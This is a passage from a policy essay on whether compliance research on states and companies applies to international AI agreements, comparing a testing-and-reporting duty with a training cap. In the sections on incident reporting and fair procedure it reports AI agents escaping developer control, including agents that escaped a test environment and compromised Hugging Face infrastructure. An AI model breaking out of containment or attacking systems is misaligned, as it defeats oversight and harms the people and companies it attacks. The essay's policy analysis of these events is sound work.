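Companies are reasonably comparable to governments in some ways. Both fear falling behind a rival, report on themselves, and help write the rules they follow. The companies' record suggests that they keep promises that are easy to keep and visible, such as publishing a document, more reliably than promises that are demanding or hard for outsiders to check. Downs and colleagues would expect the same of states.

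But companies are subject to governments that can coerce them. The 2023 pledges came while Congress was considering legislation, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 allowed the state to fine large developers for not following their own published frameworks. So even good compliance by companies would not show that states comply without coercion. States could be more reliable than companies, because a company can change its policy quickly, whereas a government leaving a treaty usually has to give notice and may face opposition from its own courts and legislature. But a government can also classify a military AI project and hide it from auditors, journalists and most of its own officials.

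None of these studies asked the people who run AI companies whether they thought a pledge was fair or felt bound by it. The scores therefore can't distinguish a company that believes it ought to keep its word from one that is protecting its reputation. Researchers could find out more by interviewing safety staff and executives at the six Accord companies before the January deadline and comparing their answers with what the companies then do, although six companies is a very small sample.

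The company records are more directly useful for predicting whether a government could deliver what it promises. If a treaty limited how developers train models, private companies would have to do most of the work of complying, and even a government that sincerely accepted the treaty would have to find out what they were doing. The US government would currently rely partly on auditors that the companies choose and pay.

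## Which findings carry over to an international AI agreement

A treaty's terms determine how much a government must find out about its own companies. That amount can vary widely, as two hypothetical agreements show.

One possible agreement would require companies in forty countries to test their most capable models for a shared list of dangerous abilities before release, and would require the governments to tell one another about serious incidents within a week. Another would cap training. The United States, China and a few other governments would ban anyone on their territory from training a model above a set limit, and would let inspectors into their largest data centres.

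The testing duty and the cap both resemble real proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that requires audits of models, overseen by a network of government safety institutes. The institutes could also pause development, which goes further than the testing duty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is close to the cap. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training and track AI chips, with extensive verification because the members would not trust one another.

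### How AI differs from the settings researchers studied

Most of the evidence on compliance comes from areas such as policing, EU directives, ozone-depleting chemicals and laboratory games. AI differs from all of these in ways that affect which findings apply to an AI agreement.

Very few states could break the most important limits. Advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are mainly in the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). A cap on training would probably collapse if either country left, whereas an EU directive survives if Greece ignores it. On the other hand, inspectors would have fewer places to watch.

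Companies would do most of the regulated work. They also control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, as Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. But a government can act quickly against a company. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it could no longer provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person without a licence. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut them down for everyone, and the public did not regain access to Fable 5 until 30 June. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) uses the episode to argue for a more orderly process.

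Some violations are hard to detect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could check some AI agreements with existing hardware, but that others would need major investment in new equipment. A huge data centre is difficult to hide because it uses a lot of electricity, while a researcher who discovers how to train the same model with half the chips leaves much less evidence.

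The gain from cheating may be very large. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the prize in the race between the United States and China as a strategic advantage that no rival could match. But according to the summary on Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page, Ben Vagle argued in October 2026 that people who expect China to win if America slows down have misread Beijing's capabilities. If he is right, the United States would risk less by accepting a cap than many officials believe, though officials will still act on what they believe.

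An agreement's technical terms also go out of date quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gave 10²⁶ operations as the size of the largest training runs so far, and treated anything larger as a possible threat to security. This number measures how much computing a developer uses, not what the finished model can do. If developers learn to reach the same abilities with a tenth of the computing power, some models that a 10²⁶ cap was meant to stop will fall below it.

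Finally, many governments, including some rich ones, lack the capacity to carry out an AI agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues note that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which they say is less than the major private labs spend in a week. Most regulators can't afford the computing power to evaluate the best models, so they rely on what developers tell them.

### Which findings should hold, weaken or fail

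The table gives a judgement on how well each main finding should transfer. Nobody has tested any of them on an AI treaty.

| Finding | Duty to test and report | Cap on training |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules leave fewer excuses | Holds for deadlines, weakens for the tests themselves | Weakens unless members can update the limit |
| A say for all members helps | Holds, but the effect is probably small | Weakens |
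| Consistent application helps | Probably holds | Probably holds |
| Help and reporting improve compliance | Holds | Mostly fails for the leading powers |
| Sanctions support deep commitments | Holds for companies | Holds for companies, weakens between great powers |
| Domestic adoption makes rules last | Holds mainly in democracies | Weakens |

The finding about clear rules should hold for an incident-reporting deadline, which will mean the same thing in 2030 as it does now. But the effect of a technical limit changes as technology improves. The 1958 definition of the continental shelf was a bad rule partly because the area it covered expanded as drilling improved. A cap on training has the opposite defect, because the number stays the same while developers learn to do more within it.

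One response is to set the limit very low. Article IV of a draft treaty, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require states to report training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance, submit the training code, and give inspectors supervised access to the data. Article VIII would also restrict research that makes training more efficient or spreads it across many ordinary computers. That would close a loophole but make the agreement far deeper, since governments would have to police what their scientists study.

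Members could instead update the limit regularly, as the Montreal Protocol's members did when they brought forward the deadlines for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. They might have to do it often. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, warns that the automation of AI research could outpace any fixed cycle for reviewing standards. It wants developers to report on this automation to the US government every quarter and to disclose important changes within four business days.

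The finding that people cooperate more when they have a say comes mostly from groups in which every member could break the rule. Students who voted for a fine cooperated more when their votes counted, probably because they learned from the vote what to expect from the others. Almost any country could fail to report an AI incident, so a vote among forty governments might have a similar effect on compliance with the testing duty. But if 38 countries without large data centres vote for a cap, the United States learns nothing about what China will do. Giving those countries a say could still matter, because they might later sell chips to a violator or let it build on their territory.

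Applying the rules consistently should matter under both agreements. A government can easily dismiss an inspectorate that examines its laboratories more closely than its rival's, and survey experiments suggest that pointing to a critic's own misdeeds reduces support for punishment. The United States has made itself vulnerable to this reply. Rasser writes that it has no trusted, standard process for judging the security risks of advanced models, so foreign customers who lost access in June had little way of knowing whether Washington would treat the next company the same way.

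Unequal rules can still work, though. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. Many members resent this arrangement but have kept to it, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the NPT is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear states.

Help and reporting worked in the case of Russia's ozone-depleting chemicals because Russia could not easily afford to comply. A country with no AI specialists in its government would also lack the means to meet the testing duty, and staff training or shared laboratories could solve that. But if China or the United States broke a cap on AI training, the reason would almost certainly not be a lack of money or expertise. Even willing governments might need help to develop verification equipment, though.

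A duty to report AI incidents could build on existing practice. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all announced by late August 2026 that AI agents had got out of their control during the preceding weeks. They did this without a treaty, which suggests that a reporting duty is achievable, although outsiders can't tell how many incidents went unannounced.

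The findings on sanctions carry over well to companies. The June order shows that the US government can take a product off the market in a day, and the EU can fine developers. Between governments, the evidence for sanctions comes largely from trade, where a country that loses a case can comply and keep trading. If one side breaks a cap on training, the obvious penalty is for the other side to resume training too. That penalty comes too late if the violator has already built a model that gives it a decisive lead. It also may not restore the agreement, because a government can delete a model but will struggle to prove that it kept no copy.

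A treaty can also last because courts, officials and campaigners adopt it at home. An AI treaty could find some of this support in the United States. A Hoover Institution (2026) paper notes that laws on advanced AI in California and New York took effect this year. Just Security reports that four nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to freeze development of the most advanced models. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But another Just Security article notes that bills in Congress on the most capable models have repeatedly stalled in committee, and a poll doesn't show that people would base their votes on the issue.

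In China, domestic adoption would depend mostly on officials, which is a bigger problem for the cap than for the testing duty. Officials in any country can make incident reports part of their routine, but the leadership would decide whether to train a forbidden model, perhaps in a secret military programme that no court could examine.

### Why fair procedure can do more for the testing duty

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose something similar happens under the testing duty, and the victim is abroad. The developer's home government has a week to tell the other members.

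A government could avoid embarrassment by not reporting an AI incident, or by deciding that the incident was not "serious". Its officials will be less inclined to do so if the body that receives the reports protects trade secrets and treats every country alike, and if other governments report their own incidents. If rivals use the reports only to attack American companies, for example, US officials will probably start classifying very few incidents as serious. Since not much depends on any one report, a sense of obligation could plausibly determine whether a government files it.

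Now suppose the cap is in force, and American intelligence agencies see a 20 percent chance that China is secretly training a forbidden model. The president has to decide whether to do the same. Fairness has less influence here, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. If the United States keeps to the cap while China breaks it, it loses 100 points. If the United States breaks the cap, it loses 10 points whatever China does, because the agreement collapses.

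On these numbers, the United States complies only while it thinks the chance of Chinese cheating is below 10 percent. If its officials regard the cap as legitimate, and breaking it would cause them another 4 points of discomfort, they will comply up to a 14 percent chance. At 20 percent they break the cap whether or not they consider it legitimate. If inspectors reduced the estimated chance to 5 percent, the United States would comply even if its officials felt no obligation. Under the testing duty, by contrast, a government that would be 3 points better off hiding an incident would report it to avoid 4 points of discomfort.

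The result depends heavily on how much American leaders think they would lose by breaking the cap. If they thought that the forbidden model could also kill many Americans, they might put that loss at 50 points instead of 10. They would then comply until the chance of Chinese cheating reached 50 percent, or 54 percent if they also felt the sense of obligation. A shared fear of the technology could therefore increase compliance with a cap much more than any improvement in procedure.

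Fairness still affects compliance with the cap, mostly through what each side believes about the other. Inspectors can lower suspicion only if both governments trust their reports, and neither government will trust an inspectorate that the other controls. Fairness also affects whether the two sides agree to a cap at all, since experienced policymakers tend to reject offers they consider lopsided. A limit just above what American companies have already built, and just below what Chinese companies need to catch up, would look like an attempt to preserve the American lead.

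Compliance with the testing duty may also be good because the duty requires very little. In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026), OpenAI called for a federal framework based on state safety laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* lists these as laws in California and New York and a bill in Illinois. A treaty that copied rules the largest developers already accept would probably have an excellent compliance record, as whaling quotas did when they matched what the industry wanted to catch.

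The testing duty would become deeper if a failed test could stop a release. A developer might then lose months to a competitor, and its government would come under pressure to overlook the result. The treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would therefore be harder to comply with than a simple testing duty. Most of its text concerns audits, but the treaty starts to resemble the cap once the safety institutes can order a pause.

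### What the 2026 proposals assume about compliance

Several people proposed international action on AI in 2026, and each proposal fits a different explanation of why states comply.

Harold Koh criticised Franck for not explaining how governments absorb a rule. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Beatrice Walton (2026) argue that technology leaders' own warnings about AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Koh's theory implies that such efforts can work before there is a treaty, if lawyers can persuade officials and courts to accept an interpretation of existing law.

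Koh has already tried this with cyberattacks. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* describes how he and other experts formed the Oxford Process during the pandemic because official efforts to develop norms had stalled. They published statements on how international law applies to cyberattacks on targets such as hospitals and elections, and more than 100 leaders in the field signed each one. The group plans to take up AI.

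The same method could suit incidents like the Hugging Face breach. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Lawyers could argue that this covers a government that knows a company's agents keep escaping and does nothing. The rule is old and already part of general international law, so it would do better on symbolic validation and adherence than a new declaration. But the lawyers would still have to persuade governments to accept their reading, and they would find it hard to derive a numerical cap on training from a general duty not to harm other states.

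In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) focus on checking compliance. They argue that governments can constrain the development and release of advanced AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Reporting and audits are managerial tools. Verification also serves the enforcement model, which requires a breach to be verified before anyone can punish it.

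Their claim has some support. *Verification for International AI Governance* reached a similar conclusion about many agreements under pessimistic assumptions. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) also treats a trusted verification system as one of the most important ways to reduce the risks. It includes the properties of a training run among the claims one party might confirm about another.

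The political obstacles are harder. Wilkinson and colleagues think that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty. Even perfect verification would leave open Iklé's old question of what happens after a violation is detected. Exposure might be enough for the testing duty, but for the cap, the other side has to be able to respond before the violator benefits.

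Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, doubt that governments will agree to much before something goes badly wrong. They expect a crisis to change what governments see as their interests, and they want drafts and institutions ready when it does, an approach they call "second-best".

Three earlier crises led to different degrees of international reform. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to much stricter bank regulation. It hit all the major economies at once, people broadly understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to lead. COVID-19 killed millions of people but produced no robust system for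 dealing with similar threats, partly because governments blamed one another and competed for vaccines.

They conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it harms all the major powers equally, has a clear cause, and falls in a field with respected experts and existing institutions. They therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance and give AI safety institutes formal powers in an emergency. They point out that a draft Montreal Protocol amendment on hydrofluorocarbons was ready years before governments adopted one at Kigali in 2016.

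This is a sensible precaution, but three cases can't show which features made the difference. An AI crisis may also look more like COVID-19 than like a bank failure. If an agent shut down power stations in one country, that country's government might wonder whether another country had sent it. And although a crisis helps governments sign an agreement, it may not help them keep it. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the opportunity for reform passes as attention moves elsewhere. A cap that depends on fear could weaken in the same way.

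### Whether broad participation costs too much time

Inclusive procedures take time, and critics of large AI negotiations have a good case. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that consensus talks at the UN may produce only the minimum that every country will accept. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) called the February summit in New Delhi too crowded to produce a meaningful agreement. Indian officials had expected a quarter of a million people. The paper favoured working out solutions in smaller groups and expanding them later.

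Simple arithmetic supports the critics. Suppose each government has a 95 percent chance of accepting a strict clause unchanged, independently of the others. If all must agree, the clause has about a 70 percent chance of passing unchanged with seven governments and a 13 percent chance with forty.

Delay can also weaken a clause even if its wording stays the same. If the computing power needed to build a model of a given ability halves each year, a cap on computing power that takes three years to negotiate will permit models that would have needed eight times the cap when the talks began. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), which supports broad participation, says the UN's process is likely to take several years.

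Defenders of participation can reply that the arithmetic is an argument against vetoes. If two thirds of the forty governments could adopt the clause, it would almost certainly pass. A two-thirds rule works for the testing duty, because a government that loses the vote gives up little by complying. It works much less well for the cap, because neither the United States nor China would let other countries outvote it on a question of national security.

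Excluding countries also has drawbacks. Poorer countries had little influence over the financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis, although the crisis had damaged their economies. Wilkinson and colleagues say that the new system was imposed on the excluded countries and helped entrench inequalities that persist today. In the case of AI, countries that can't exceed a cap now may be able to as training gets cheaper, and they might not feel bound by a limit that two powers set for their own convenience.

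China may also insist on negotiations open to many countries. In July 2025 it became the first major power to formally propose an international institution for AI, according to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog. The proposal may be partly a bid for influence among developing countries, but an agreement that the United States negotiated only with its allies would leave out China, the other country whose participation it most needs.

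*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both companies and states. Such an assembly could give a limit on AI a better claim to moral legitimacy than a bargain between two governments would. But those governments would still have to implement the limit, and research on procedures gives little reason to think they would feel bound by an assembly they had no part in.

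The best compromise is probably to involve different countries at different stages. Preparing drafts before a crisis, as Wilkinson and colleagues suggest, would give many governments time to comment. All members could help write the rules for the testing duty from the start, and a smaller technical body could update the tests. The United States and China would have to agree on the cap's limit and inspections first, because the cap would not work without those two countries.

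Other countries would then join an agreement whose main terms they could no longer change. The EU's newer members did this and mostly kept the rules, but they got money, expert help and access to a huge market. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* relies more on exclusion, since it would bar non-members from owning, without supervision, chips that could lead to superintelligence. A country might well join on those terms, but the founders would learn little about whether it considered the terms fair. The founders could offer more in return, such as access to the models that the cap permits and a vote on later changes to the cap.
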